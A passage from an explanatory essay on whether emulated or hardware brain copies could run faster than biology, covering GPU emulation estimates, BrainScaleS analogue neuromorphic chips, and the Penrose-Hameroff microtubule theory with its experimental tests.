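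The network is also far simpler than a real brain. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. During a visual task, the simulated brain's activity correlated with scans of the real one at above 0.65, but the team had first adjusted the model to fit such scans.

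Other teams have made their simulations more detailed rather than larger. In 2025, a team led by the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*, each simulated neuron has a branching shape divided into many compartments, and the program tracks the voltage and the flow of charged particles in each compartment. This kind of model can represent events within a neuron's branches that the Fudan model cannot, but it needs far more computing per neuron.

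Heninger remarks that silicon would run a brain model extremely slowly. That is true of the human-scale attempts so far, but it does not mean that silicon must always be slow.

### The estimate of five times real time

A 2026 LessWrong post estimated that a detailed human emulation on Nvidia's H100 GPUs could in practice run at no more than about five times real time. Its author used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote most of the appendices, so the arithmetic deserves checking.

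The post starts from Zanichelli and colleagues' 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind a brain simulation needs, so real-time speed would take

1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 209,000 GPUs.

However, 98% of the work is updating synapses, most of which are idle at any moment. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives avoids most of that work. Memory is then the main constraint, since the GPUs must store every synapse, even the idle ones. The post's final figure is 20,000 GPUs, each holding about 4.3 million neurons.

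The simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds. To run at five times real time, the machine must finish each step in 20 microseconds, and at ten times, in 10. According to the post, updating the neurons alone takes 11 microseconds per step.

That figure is about right. The neurons account for 2% of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 28 trillion operations per step. Each of the 20,000 GPUs must do 1.4 billion of them, which takes 21 microseconds at 67 trillion a second. Lower-precision arithmetic roughly doubles the speed, cutting the time to 10.4 microseconds. At five times real time, that leaves about 9 microseconds for delivering spikes and updating the active synapses.

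Those 9 microseconds may not be enough. If neurons fire once a second on average, each GPU has to update about 850,000 of the brain's 170 trillion synapses in every step. The post allows 3 to 5 petabytes for all the synapses, or roughly 24 bytes each, so each GPU has to move about 40 megabytes to read and rewrite the active ones. An H100's memory moves around 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes about 12 microseconds. A GPU can move data while it calculates, so a factor of five is still possible, but only with a very efficient program.

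The memory figures don't quite match either. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20,000 of them hold 1.6 petabytes, about half of the post's lower estimate for the synapses. Storing 3 to 5 petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 GPUs, unless someone found a way to compress the data. The extra GPUs would make the emulation more expensive but potentially faster, because spreading the neurons over more GPUs would cut the time for updating them to between 3.5 and 6 microseconds. If that were the only limit, the emulation could run at 17 to 28 times real time.

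So the limit of five comes largely from the choice of 20,000 GPUs. According to the post, each emulation would cost $40,000 an hour even with that number, and adding more would raise the cost. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone would run many fast emulations on GPUs like these, but it is not a physical limit.

The post gives a second limit of about 100 times real time. At that speed, a single exchange over the network would take up the whole time step, no matter how many GPUs were used. The cortex machines have the same problem, and in both cases it applies in full only to neurons with very short connections, which can share a chip.

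Physics allows much higher speeds. Light in an optical fibre would cross a machine 100 metres wide in 0.5 microseconds, while the brain's fastest axons need 1 millisecond to carry a signal 10 centimetres. Long-distance signals could therefore keep up with a brain running 2,000 times faster than ours. At that speed, each 0.1-millisecond step would last 50 nanoseconds. Light in a fibre travels 10 metres in that time, so chips that exchange spikes at every step would have to be within 10 metres of each other.

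The chips themselves might limit the speed further. If each step takes 100 ticks of a 1 GHz clock, as in the earlier example of a single neuron, the maximum is 1,000 times real time. No one knows how to build such a machine at the scale of a human brain, and it would use an enormous amount of power. Still, these physical limits allow speeds hundreds of times higher than the post's estimate for 20,000 GPUs.

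### The missing rules of learning

A fast emulation would be of little use if it couldn't learn. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories because its synapses never change.

Brains change on several timescales. A synapse can temporarily strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second, and modellers have reasonably good equations for this. Learning also depends on changes that develop over minutes or hours and can last much longer. Over days and weeks, neurons form new synapses and lose old ones. These slower processes are much less well understood.

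In the best-known rule for lasting change in synapses, the order of two spikes determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the simple version of this rule doesn't capture what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More elaborate rules do better in laboratory experiments, but nobody knows whether they hold during ordinary activity in a living brain.

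Finding out how synapses change is difficult because biologists would have to follow many individual synapses in an intact brain for hours or days. The methods that show every synapse in detail require dead tissue, so a connectome records how strong the connections were when the animal died, but not how they would have changed.

Small errors in the rules could matter a great deal. Sleep loss and some sedatives impair memory in people with normal wiring. The LessWrong post suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but with altered learning, moods and personality.

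Running the emulation faster would not fix this. Suppose an emulation with fixed synapses behaves normally for ten minutes of its own time before the lack of new memories makes it incoherent. It would complete those ten minutes in two minutes at five times real time, and in 0.6 seconds at 1,000 times real time, but it would not get through an eleventh minute of normal thought at either speed. A mathematician who needs a week to find a proof has to remember on Tuesday what failed on Monday, so this emulation could not finish the proof at any speed.

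Slow simulations also make learning rules harder to discover. At the speeds of the Fudan simulation, testing a learning rule over one biological day would take between 65 and 119 days. The fly model on Loihi could simulate a day of low activity in about 78 minutes, but the method used to fit it on 12 chips works only if synapses don't change. If synapses that share a memory entry changed in different ways, each would need its own entry.

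If researchers do find the rules, time rescaling will apply to them as it does to everything else in the brain. Januszewski and Jain describe some progress, a study led by Columbia University that combined a wiring map of a region in the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to explain how it learns. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

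## Analogue chips that behave like neurons but run faster

A digital simulator has to recalculate every neuron's voltage at each time step, which limits its speed. An analogue chip can skip this calculation. On the BrainScaleS chips, designed at Heidelberg University, each neuron is an electrical circuit whose voltage rises and falls much as a biological neuron's does, only faster. While the network runs, "no differential equation gets solved", as Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) write in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*. Building a physical copy that follows the brain's equations at a higher rate is the third route to faster thinking.

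### Capacitance and conductance

A neuron's membrane stores electric charge, as a capacitor does, and lets some of it leak away. In *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array*, Aamir, Stradmann and colleagues (2018) describe a circuit that does the same. Both obey

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I,

where V is the voltage, E is the resting voltage and I is the incoming current. The capacitance C is the amount of charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt, and the conductance g measures how easily charge leaks out. Dividing by g gives

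(C/g) dV/dt = −(V − E) + I/g.

This is the equation for the neurons in the simulated piece of cortex, with R = 1/g and the time constant τ = C/g. Without input, the gap between V and E shrinks to about 37% of its size in one time constant.

Suppose a living neuron has a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a conductance of 10 nanosiemens, and its electronic copy has 1 picofarad and 100 nanosiemens. Then

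in tissue: 100 picofarads ÷ 10 nanosiemens = 10 milliseconds

on the chip: 1 picofarad ÷ 100 nanosiemens = 10 microseconds.

The copy runs 1,000 times faster because its capacitance is a hundredth of the neuron's and its conductance is ten times greater. The incoming current must also be ten times larger for the voltage to reach the same values.

The chip's voltages don't have to match those in a living neuron. According to the review *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors*, the first BrainScaleS system has about 500 millivolts between a neuron's reset value and its threshold, far more than a living neuron has. If the designers scale up every voltage in proportion, the circuit still fires at the corresponding moments.

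To rescale time, designers have to shorten the other time constants by the same factor. Aamir and colleagues took their target ranges from published brain models: 7 to 50 milliseconds of biological time for membrane time constants, 1 to 100 milliseconds for synaptic ones, and up to 10 milliseconds for the pause after a spike. On a chip running 1,000 times faster, each millisecond becomes a microsecond.

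Silicon circuits naturally run this fast. To have a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the 1-picofarad circuit would need either a capacitor 1,000 times larger, which would take up a lot of the chip, or a conductance 1,000 times smaller. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) notes that the BrainScaleS circuits, with their large currents and small capacitors, can't run slowly enough to interact with the world in real time.

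### From 10,000 times to 1,000 times

The first system, BrainScaleS-1, occupies a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into separate chips, but the Heidelberg group and its partners leave this one whole and add wiring between its 384 chips. Vogginger and Mayr (2026), in *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System*, report that it can hold nearly 200,000 neurons and about 44 million synapses and runs 10,000 times faster than biology. At that speed, it takes 8.6 seconds to reproduce a day of brain activity. BrainScaleS-1 runs 500 times faster than neuroAIx, the fastest digital machine for the standard cortex model, though it can't hold all of that model.

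BrainScaleS-2 normally runs only 1,000 times faster than biology. Friedmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2016), in *Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System*, say they fixed the factor at 1,000 to make it easier to match the analogue circuits to the model equations. The lower speed also means the rest of the chip has fewer spikes to carry each second. A neuron that fires 10 times a second in tissue fires 10,000 times a second on BrainScaleS-2 and 100,000 times a second on BrainScaleS-1.

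Experiments in which a simulated animal responds to its surroundings also benefit. Pehle and colleagues report that these were difficult on BrainScaleS-1 because its neurons had no fast, predictable link to the program simulating the surroundings. The higher speed-up factor made any delay in that link more serious.

The main reason for building BrainScaleS-2 was to make learning more flexible. BrainScaleS-1 has one type of learning rule wired into its circuits, based on the timing of pairs of spikes. In *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) call this its main shortcoming and say they knew about it from the start. Their 180-nanometre technology left too little room for a more flexible design. BrainScaleS-2 uses 65-nanometre technology, which makes room for digital processors beside the analogue neurons.

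### Learning at high speed

On BrainScaleS-2, every synapse contains a small circuit that measures the time between spikes. When a spike arrives, a capacitor starts to charge at a steady rate. If the receiving neuron then fires, the capacitor's voltage shows how much time has passed. The circuit turns this voltage into a number that is larger for shorter intervals and adds it to a running total. It keeps a separate total for spikes in the opposite order. A processor on the chip reads the totals, calculates new synaptic strengths and writes them to memory. Since the calculation is a program, researchers can change the learning rule without changing the chip.

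The processor that handles learning has to keep pace with the neurons. *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019) describes a prototype whose processor ran at 100 million clock ticks a second. That gives it 100,000 ticks per biological second at 1,000 times biological speed, but it would have only 10,000 to do the same work at 10,000 times.

After wandering in search of food, a bee can fly straight back to its nest because its brain keeps track of the direction and distance travelled. Pehle and colleagues describe a scaled-down version of a published model of this ability, running on BrainScaleS-2. Sensory neurons receive the direction of the light, and another group of neurons stores the route as changes in synaptic strength. A processor on the chip simulates the bee's movements and surroundings. In each trial the simulated bee forages, returns to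 the nest and then circles it in 200 milliseconds instead of 200 seconds.

The researchers then used an evolutionary search to improve the network's connections. Over 200 generations of 1,000 bees each, the bees came to circle the nest more tightly. The search took about 12 hours, but would have taken 448 days at natural speed. The whole experiment was therefore nearly 900 times faster, including the time spent setting up trials and choosing the best bees.

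The bee's world was also a program, so it was easy to run 1,000 times faster too. A physical body can sometimes keep up with the chip. In another experiment that Pehle and colleagues describe, a BrainScaleS-2 network moved a light sensor over an illuminated surface to find the brightest spot. Its motors, the kind that position the heads in a hard drive, could respond to pulses lasting about 10 microseconds. So a small, light body in still surroundings can move much faster than an animal.

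Neither network learned anything that would take a real brain hours to consolidate. Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) began to address this in *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware*, using a rule in which calcium inside the cell drives changes at a synapse. The rule draws on the hypothesis that recent activity leaves a temporary tag on the synapse, and that the change lasts only if the cell supplies certain proteins before the tag fades. At 1,000 times biological speed, an hour of this process takes 3.6 seconds.

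Analogue circuits on BrainScaleS-2 represented the calcium, while the chip's processors solved the learning rule's equations in time steps, so part of the system is a digital simulation. The simulation's numbers have limited precision, and rounding them to the nearest unit can erase small changes. For example, a value that should grow by a tenth of the smallest unit at each step would never change. The team instead rounded up or down at random, so that such a value grows by one unit in about one step out of ten. With this method and a suitable time step, the chip matched a software model under four standard patterns of stimulation. The test covered a single synapse, so it shows that the rule can run fast but not that a network can use it to learn.

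### Circuits that differ from one another

Manufacturing variations make every analogue circuit slightly different. If one neuron's capacitor is 10% too large, that neuron runs about 909 times faster than a biological one, while its neighbours run 1,000 times faster. Warming a brain also causes a mismatch in speeds, but a more severe one.

Engineers correct such differences by calibration, repeatedly measuring each circuit and adjusting its settings until it behaves as intended. Every neuron on BrainScaleS-2 has 24 adjustable analogue values. When Pehle and colleagues gave all 512 neurons on a chip the same settings, the neurons behaved differently. After calibration, their properties clustered around the targets. Each chip needs its own settings, which is related to what the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation.

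Calibration doesn't remove random noise, and the circuits also drift with temperature and time. Heninger's worry about tiny fluctuations in real neurons applies to these circuits too, so such fluctuations don't by themselves prevent a fast copy. But a copy with different noise might behave differently, and nobody knows how closely the noise would have to match.

### Too few synapses

A digital machine such as neuroAIx can use the same circuit for many neurons in turn, but an analogue circuit has to represent the same neuron throughout because its voltage is always changing. The size of an analogue network therefore depends on how many circuits fit on the hardware.

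Each neuron circuit on BrainScaleS-1 has only 224 synapses in the version that Vogginger and Mayr studied. Designers can join up to 64 circuits into one neuron with 14,336 inputs, but this leaves fewer neurons. The standard cortex model needs about 3,900 inputs per neuron:

3,900 ÷ 224 ≈ 17.4, so each neuron needs at least 18 circuits

196,608 circuits ÷ 18 ≈ 10,900 neurons.

A wafer could hold at most a seventh of the model's 77,169 neurons, and it has 44 million synapses, while the model has about 300 million. Senk and colleagues report that only a scaled-down version of the model currently fits on the system. That version used about 12 billionths of a joule per synaptic event, a quarter of what neuroAIx needs for the full model.

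A network that seems small enough for the wafer may still not fit. Up to 64 neurons share each of the wafer's communication lines, and the lines can be connected only at certain points. Sometimes the mapping software finds no free hardware synapse for a connection in the model and leaves it out. Vogginger and Mayr developed a method for predicting these losses, which can result from either the hardware or the software. In a copy of a particular brain, each lost synapse might be part of something the person had learned.

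The surviving synapses can also take only a limited number of strengths. BrainScaleS-1 stores each strength with 4 bits, which allows 16 levels, and BrainScaleS-2 uses 6 bits, which allows 64.

Copying a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 2.3 million wafers like BrainScaleS-1, even with no losses. Newer manufacturing technology could fit more on each wafer, but the wafers would still have to exchange spikes quickly enough.

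### Spikes that arrive late

Each neuron in BrainScaleS runs on its own circuit, so adding neurons or activity doesn't slow the neurons down. The fly simulation on Loihi 2 did slow down as activity rose. But an analogue machine, unlike a digital one, can't pause its neurons until every spike has arrived, so if the communication lines stay overloaded, spikes arrive late or get lost.

Delays become more serious as the speed-up factor rises. At 10,000 times biological speed, a message that takes 100 nanoseconds arrives a millisecond late in biological time.

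BrainScaleS-2 does not yet use whole wafers, so larger networks have to span separate chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, found that spikes took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips in a four-chip prototype, equivalent to 0.9 to 1.3 milliseconds of biological time. That delay is about a tenth of a typical membrane time constant and is acceptable for many long connections. It is too long for the shortest connections in the standard cortex model, which take 0.1 milliseconds, so neurons joined by those connections would have to share a chip.

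Ilmberger and Schemmel point out that users can lower the speed-up factor when delays cause problems. At 500 times biological speed, the same 1.3-microsecond delay would equal only 0.65 milliseconds of biological time. They expect to be able to connect at least 120 chips, with about 61,000 neuron circuits and 15 million synapses, which would add another 0.4 microseconds of delay. At that size, communication limits how fast the network can usefully run more than the speed of the neurons does.

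### Neurons made from lasers and superconductors

Some proposed devices would be much faster than BrainScaleS. *Ultrafast neural sampling with spiking nanolasers* (Boikov, de Rossi and Petrovici, 2025) sets out a design for artificial neurons that signal with light. Mihai Petrovici, of the University of Bern, also discusses brain-inspired hardware in The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026).

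Each neuron is a tiny laser with one section that amplifies light and another that absorbs it. Outside energy builds up in the amplifying section until it produces more light than the absorber can take in, and the laser emits a brief pulse. The pulse uses up the stored energy, so the laser can't fire again until it has recovered. Between pulses, the laser's ability to amplify light follows approximately the same equation as the voltage of a simple model neuron with random noise.

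Experimenters have built a single laser that produces such pulses nanoseconds apart, but networks of these lasers exist only in theory. Boikov and colleagues calculated how connected lasers could perform tasks such as completing a partial image, and they project speeds several orders of magnitude beyond current neuromorphic systems. If nanoseconds replaced milliseconds throughout a network, it would run about a million times faster than the brain. A connection with a biological delay of 0.1 milliseconds would have to deliver its signal in 0.1 nanoseconds, during which light travels only 3 centimetres. In the proposed design, light detectors and electronic circuits between the lasers would add further delay.

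Superconducting neurons are at a similarly early stage. They use Josephson junctions, which can produce pulses lasting picoseconds (trillionths of a second) when cooled close to absolute zero. In 2017 Kenneth Segall and colleagues built and tested a circuit of two such neurons that influenced each other's firing. Here too, speeds for brain-like systems are projections.

### Knowing what to copy

BrainScaleS is good evidence that a system can work unlike a digital computer without being fixed in speed. Its neurons operate without a program or a clock, and their voltages vary continuously. Its synapses store their strengths in the same place that they act on incoming spikes. In these respects the hardware resembles a brain more than a digital computer, yet it runs 1,000 or 10,000 times faster than a brain.

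A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the chips speed up a model of neurons, not neurons themselves. The designers chose equations simple enough to build, though they included more than the basic membrane equation. BrainScaleS-2 neurons can become harder to trigger after repeated firing, and several circuits can be joined to imitate a neuron's branches. But the chips, like the fly model, leave out neuropeptides. If thought depends on neuropeptides, someone would have to add a faster equivalent.

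Premise 3, that nobody knows the brain's architecture, is therefore a bigger problem for a physical copy than for a program. A programmer who has left something out can rewrite the code, but the Heidelberg group needed a new chip to change the learning rule built into BrainScaleS-1. They built the better-understood behaviour of neurons into the new chip's analogue circuits and left the less certain learning rules to software.

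Turing's copyist knew exactly what to copy, but anyone building a faster copy of a brain would need to know which of the brain's properties affect thinking and how quickly each one changes, so that the copy could speed up all those changes together. They wouldn't need to know how the properties combine to produce a thought.

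## The theory that thought depends on quantum events in neurons

A digital computer could also calculate everything the Heidelberg chips copy, though more slowly. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose believes that human understanding depends on a process that no computer program could reproduce at any speed. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed where in the brain this process happens. In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) set out their theory and answer two decades of criticism. The theory is the strongest version of premise 2, that the brain's architecture is unlike a digital computer's, and it includes a formula for how long each quantum event takes.

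### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. If a formal system F can prove the basic facts of arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then there is a true statement S that F cannot prove. Roughly, S is the statement "F does not prove S".

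Penrose applies this to mathematicians by supposing that some formal system F captures all the reasoning they use to establish truths. They trust their own reasoning, so they take F to be consistent. By Gödel's theorem, they can then see that S is true. But F cannot prove S, so the mathematicians know something that F does not capture, which contradicts the assumption. Penrose concludes that no formal system, and so no program, can capture mathematical understanding.

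The standard reply is that the argument works only if we can know that our own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's theorem shows only that S is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional itself. To conclude that S is true, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent. A system that captured all human mathematical reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to recognise as a description of their own mind, let alone to see that it was consistent. The system might also be inconsistent. The logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms that he thought were sound, but Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

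Most scholars reject Penrose's argument. The physical theory could still be right about what happens inside neurons, but without the argument there is much less reason to think a computer couldn't imitate the results.

### How long a collapse takes

Penrose looked for a non-computable process in an unsettled part of quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, such as being in two places at once. The superposition changes smoothly until someone measures where the particle is and finds it in only one place. Physicists call this sudden change collapse, and they disagree about what causes it.

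Penrose's answer is gravity. Each possible arrangement of mass would curve space and time slightly differently, and he argues that a superposition of two such curvatures is unstable. It therefore collapses by itself, without an observer, after a time

τ ≈ ħ/E_G.

Here τ is the average time to collapse, though any single collapse may come sooner or later, as with radioactive decay. The constant ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If they are the same object in two positions, E_G is the energy needed to move two copies of the object from the same place to those positions, against their gravitational attraction. The physicist Lajos Diósi had already proposed a similar formula. By Hameroff and Penrose's estimates, a lone electron might stay in a superposition for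 thousands of years, while a 10-kilogram cat would collapse almost instantly.

In this theory, the brain's superpositions occur in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Microtubules are made of a protein called tubulin, and each neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose propose that signals from synapses set up a superposition across the microtubules of many neurons, and that this superposition processes information until it collapses. In their account, the collapse is a moment of consciousness. It leaves each tubulin in a definite state, and these states influence whether the neurons fire. In standard quantum mechanics the outcome of a collapse is random, but Hameroff and Penrose suggest that unknown physics selects it in a non-computable way.

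They originally matched these events to a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, which gives each event 25 milliseconds:

E_G ≈ ħ/τ = 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ ÷ 0.025 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules.

In one passage Hameroff and Penrose give about 10⁻²⁹ joules instead, which does not fit their own formula. Either figure is tiny compared with the heat energy of a single molecule in the brain, and critics have asked how so little energy could affect a protein. Hameroff and Penrose answer that E_G only determines how long the superposition lasts and exerts no force.

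The size of E_G depends on how much mass is in two places at once. A carbon nucleus that moves by about its own width contributes roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus and a is its radius. This is about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so a 25-millisecond event needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon atoms, so the event needs roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose arrive at 2 × 10¹⁰. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, their figure corresponds to 20,000 neurons.

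### A larger E_G gives a faster rate

Since ħ is fixed, only increasing E_G can shorten the time to collapse. The tubulin counts in the first two rows of the table are Hameroff and Penrose's, and the others are based on the assumption that E_G rises in proportion to the number of tubulins.

| Time to collapse | E_G (joules) | Tubulins in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2.1 × 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁹ |
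| 25 milliseconds | 4.2 × 10⁻³³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 12.5 milliseconds | 8.4 × 10⁻³³ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.025 milliseconds | 4.2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |

The last row describes an event a thousand times faster than the usual 25 milliseconds. It would need only about two millionths of the tubulin in a brain, based on a total of 10¹⁹. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review by Ma and Wang (2026), gives that total.

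Hameroff and Penrose accept that the rate can vary. They mention Tibetan monks whose brains show an 80 Hz rhythm during meditation, and suggest that this would involve up to twice as much of the brain as a 40 Hz rhythm. They also write that future evolution might give brains a larger E_G and a shorter τ.

In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose added a version in which collapses take only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Conscious moments then follow the beat between two microtubule vibrations, like the slow pulsing of two slightly mistuned strings. Vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 million cycles a second would produce 40 beats a second. The collapse times they have considered range from half a second to about a hundred-millionth of a second, a factor of 50 million. The theory sets how fast any given superposition collapses, but it doesn't rule out superpositions that collapse faster.

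### Can a superposition last long enough?

A quantum system can lose its superposition through any interaction with its surroundings that depends on which state the system is in. Physicists call this loss decoherence. Engineers cool many quantum computers to near absolute zero to limit it, whereas the brain is warm and wet.

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Tegmark (1999) calculated how long superpositions in the brain could last. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of its membrane at once. Collisions with neighbouring ions and water molecules would end this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered a kink of electric charge that travels along the tube and is in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. The pull of a single nearby ion would destroy that superposition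 in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A 25-millisecond quantum event would need it to last 250 billion times as long.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed a model nobody held. In their theory, the two positions of each atomic nucleus are only femtometres (millionths of a nanometre) apart, about ten million times closer than Tegmark assumed. With this and other corrections, they calculated that a superposition could last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula predicts superpositions will last for less time at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters observe.

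Even 10⁻⁴ seconds is 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond event. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues proposed that a gel of the protein actin surrounds the microtubules, orders the water nearby and shields them from stray ions, which would let the superposition last between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. Their estimate also uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin, but the theory requires billions of tubulins in one shared superposition, and larger superpositions generally decohere faster.

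Tegmark also argued more generally that even a well-isolated part of the brain would decohere as soon as it exchanged information with neurons, which it would have to do to affect thought. Hameroff and Penrose reply that microtubules could alternate between isolation and communication, perhaps 40 times a second.

The newer version of the theory requires superpositions to last only about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ seconds, and some laboratory results come close to that. Ma and Wang describe experiments in which energy from absorbed light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along microtubules and persisted for about 10⁻⁸ seconds, which is hard to explain without quantum effects. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that two anaesthetics reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. That is a modest change for drugs that abolish consciousness,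 and the microtubules were in solution, not in a living brain. Even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin. Nobody has shown anything like the superposition of 10¹⁵ tubulins that, by Ma and Wang's figures, a collapse in 10⁻⁷ seconds would require.

### An underground test of gravity-related collapse

Penrose's formula gives only the time to collapse, and Diósi supplied the details of what happens during it. In his version, random disturbances constantly jostle all matter, and jostled electric charges give off faint radiation. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, which is deep enough underground to avoid most cosmic rays.

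The amount of radiation the theory predicts depends on R₀, the distance over which it spreads each particle's mass. The theory has to spread the mass because, if particles were perfect points, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse at once. The smaller R₀ is, the more radiation the particles emit. Donadi and colleagues found no convincing sign of this radiation, which means that R₀ must be at least 0.054 nanometres. Penrose had suggested using the natural spread in a nucleus's position, but that is only about 0.005 nanometres in cold germanium, so the experiment ruled out the combination of his suggestion and Diósi's dynamics.

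Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, reject the claim people have since made that the result refutes gravity-related collapse in general. The group includes Diósi and several members of the original team. They point out that Penrose's formula on its own predicts no radiation, so the experiment did not test it. Diósi's version also survives if R₀ is large enough, although XENONnT, a dark matter detector, has now raised the minimum to 0.45 nanometres. Other versions are not subject to these limits. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes one in which collapse involves no random jostling and so produces no radiation.

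If Diósi's dynamics are correct, the limit on R₀ still counts against the microtubule theory. The figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins comes from treating each nucleus as a compact ball a few femtometres across, though Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge great uncertainty about this. If the mass of a nucleus were instead spread over 0.45 nanometres, moving it a few femtometres would barely change the distribution of mass. By a rough calculation, E_G would fall by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. A 25-millisecond event would then need more than 10²⁴ tubulins, about 100,000 times as many as the brain contains. So the theory needs a different account of collapse, which Penrose has not supplied.

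### Microtubules and anaesthesia

If consciousness depends on microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disrupting them, and a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay the loss of consciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They gave each rat the anaesthetic isoflurane repeatedly, before and after an injection of epothilone B, a drug that binds to microtubules. Each time, they measured how long the rat took to lose the reflex of turning over when placed on its back. After the injection, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average.

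The rats always received the injection after the comparison sessions, so they might have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, over about 70 days of repeated sessions. When the researchers left out eight unusual measurements from the main experiment, the likely range for the drug's effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds.

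Later work supports a link between microtubules and anaesthesia. Ma and Wang report that a study in mice broadly replicated the effect with other microtubule drugs. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory behind the rat experiment, calls the mouse result a dramatic confirmation that the drugs interact with isoflurane.

Microtubules could play a role in anaesthesia without quantum effects. They carry supplies to synapses, and an anaesthetic that interfered with this transport could reduce ordinary signalling between neurons. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may fit conventional theories of consciousness. Stronger evidence would be a quantum signal, measured from microtubules in a living brain, that disappears as the animal loses consciousness.

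### Not computable, but still possible to speed up

If the theory is nonetheless true, a digital computer could replay a record of past collapses, but no program could work out the outcomes of new ones. A faster processor wouldn't help, and neither would a standard quantum computer, which can solve some problems faster than a digital one but can't compute anything that a digital one can't. A simulation of the brain's neurons would leave out the part of thought that Penrose considers essential, however fast it ran.

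A non-computable process can still be sped up. For example, a device could time the clicks of a Geiger counter beside a lump of radioactive material, compare the gaps between clicks two at a time, and record a 1 if the first gap is longer and a 0 if the second is. If the decays are truly random and go on forever, the chance that any program could generate the same sequence is zero. Doubling the amount of material would still double the rate at which the device records digits. Penrose has something other than randomness in mind, but the example shows that non-computability doesn't by itself fix a process's speed.

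If engineers could build a system that uses the brain's own processes, as Chalmers suggested, they might also be able to make it faster. Just as the analogue chips outpace neurons, a device made of heavier atoms could collapse faster than microtubules. A lead nucleus has about 17.3 times the mass of a carbon nucleus and 2.6 times the radius. If it moved by its own width, its contribution to E_G would be larger by a factor of

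17.3² ÷ 2.6 ≈ 115.

With the same number of nuclei in superposition, the lead device would collapse after about 0.2 milliseconds instead of 25. Nobody knows how to build such a device. It would have to select outcomes in the same non-computable way as a brain, and everything that happens between collapses would also have to speed up.

A defender of the argument could object that the faster device wouldn't be doing the same thinking. In the theory, a conscious moment lasts about ħ/E_G, and Hameroff and Penrose suggest that a larger E_G makes an experience more intense. Since ħ is fixed, shortening the moment would also intensify it. But a mathematician who found the same proof by the same reasoning in an hour instead of a week would have thought faster, even if the experience was more intense.

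## The view that thought depends on the brain's living material

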